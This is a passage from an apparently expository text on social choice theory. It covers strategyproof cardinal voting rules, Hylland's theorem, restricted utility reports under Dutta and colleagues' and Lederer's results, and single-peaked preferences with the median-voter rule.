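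This last stage fails if every ballot must give the favourite 1 and the last choice 0, because voters can no longer shrink their utilities towards zero. On this scale, the smooth rule whose probabilities depend on θ is uniformly continuous and still uses intensities. Without a fixed scale, it would be continuous but not uniformly continuous, because tiny changes to very small utilities could change θ a great deal. The result therefore depends heavily on the scale used for utilities. A planner who fixes the scale can have a smooth strategyproof rule that uses more than rankings, though by Hylland's theorem it cannot be unanimous.

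Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, use a milder condition for assigning objects to people. They require continuity only on a normalised scale and only while the person's ranking stays the same. With three people and three objects, a strategyproof rule that meets this condition uses only rankings if it is also efficient (no other assignment raises someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's) and *non-bossy* (people cannot change others' lotteries without changing their own). Whether this holds for more than three people is an open question.

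*Bayesian incentive compatibility*, a weaker standard than strategyproofness, requires honesty to be best on average, given a voter's beliefs about the other ballots. Kim designed a cardinal rule that meets this standard and achieves a higher total utility than any rule based on rankings, in a setting where the alternatives are symmetric before voters learn their preferences. But Ehlers and colleagues prove that the rule that exactly maximises total utility fails even this standard, under mild conditions on voters' beliefs.

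### When voters may report only some utility functions

The proof for two voters relies on people who value their second choice almost as much as their favourite. Dutta and colleagues show what can happen without them. Their example has two voters and three alternatives, and the second choice can be worth at most 1 − η. If the voters agree on a favourite, it wins. Otherwise the rule tosses a coin between their favourites, with one exception. If both rank the remaining alternative second and value it at 1/2 or more, it wins with a probability of up to

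η/(1 + η),

and the favourites share the rest equally.

With η = 0.1, the compromise can win with probability up to 1/11. At that probability, two voters who value it at 0.9 each have an expected utility of about 0.536, compared with 0.5 under RD. The limit prevents another misreport. A voter who ranks a, c, b may face someone who ranks b, a, c and values a at 1/2 or more. By falsely ranking c first and a second, the first voter replaces a coin toss between a and b with a lottery in which c and b are the main contenders and a is the compromise. If the first voter values c at 0.9, this misreport would raise their expected utility if the compromise's probability were above 1/11.

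As η shrinks, this rule approaches RD. Dutta and colleagues also state a general theorem that any sequence of unanimous strategyproof rules for ever smaller η approaches a random dictatorship wherever the sequence converges. The proof relies on the flawed 2007 argument, so it needs the same repair.

Lederer points out that any U-strategyproof rule gives a strategyproof cardinal rule when voters may report only utility functions in U. The cardinal rule converts each report into a ranking and applies the U-strategyproof rule to the rankings. RD^k therefore gives a strategyproof cardinal rule if ballots use a scale from 0 to 1 and may not value the second choice above 1/(k + 1). This rule is unanimous, but it is not a random dictatorship because it elects near-unanimous favourites with certainty. Hylland's theorem does not apply because it requires a rich set of utility functions, including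 those of voters who are nearly indifferent between their two favourites.

Even if the ballot paper enforces such a limit on reports, voters may still have utilities outside it. Someone with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 cannot report them truthfully under RD^1, and may gain by putting their second choice first.

Lederer's impossibility results also limit cardinal rules. Suppose the admissible ballots of a strategyproof cardinal rule include one utility function and all its renamings. On profiles made up only of these ballots, each ranking corresponds to exactly one ballot, so the rule acts as a rule based on rankings that is strategyproof for that function and its renamings. Lederer's theorem therefore implies that the cardinal rule cannot be Condorcet-consistent when there are four or more alternatives and the number of voters is one the theorem covers.

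### Restricting rankings instead

Many theorists restrict the rankings that voters may hold but not the sizes of the utility gaps between alternatives. The standard example is *single-peaked* preferences, where the alternatives have a common left-to-right order and each voter likes an alternative less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. If the alternatives are a low, a medium and a high budget, nobody ranks the medium budget last. This leaves four of the six possible rankings, with utility gaps of any size.

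A symmetric set U does the opposite, admitting every ranking but only some sizes of gap.

Restricting rankings and restricting utilities have different effects on Condorcet-consistency. If rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, we can line up the voters' favourites from left to right and elect the middle one, which is the Condorcet winner. A voter whose favourite is to the left of the winner can change the result only by reporting a favourite to the right of the winner, which moves the result further from their true favourite. Honesty is therefore best for every utility function, and the rule doesn't need randomisation. With four or more alternatives, no symmetric restriction on utilities makes a Condorcet-consistent rule strategyproof for the numbers of voters in Lederer's theorem.

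Ehlers and colleagues' results hold under any restriction on rankings, such as single-peaked preferences, provided voters may report every utility function that fits an allowed ranking. The results therefore do not cover elections in which voters may report only utility functions with certain gaps.
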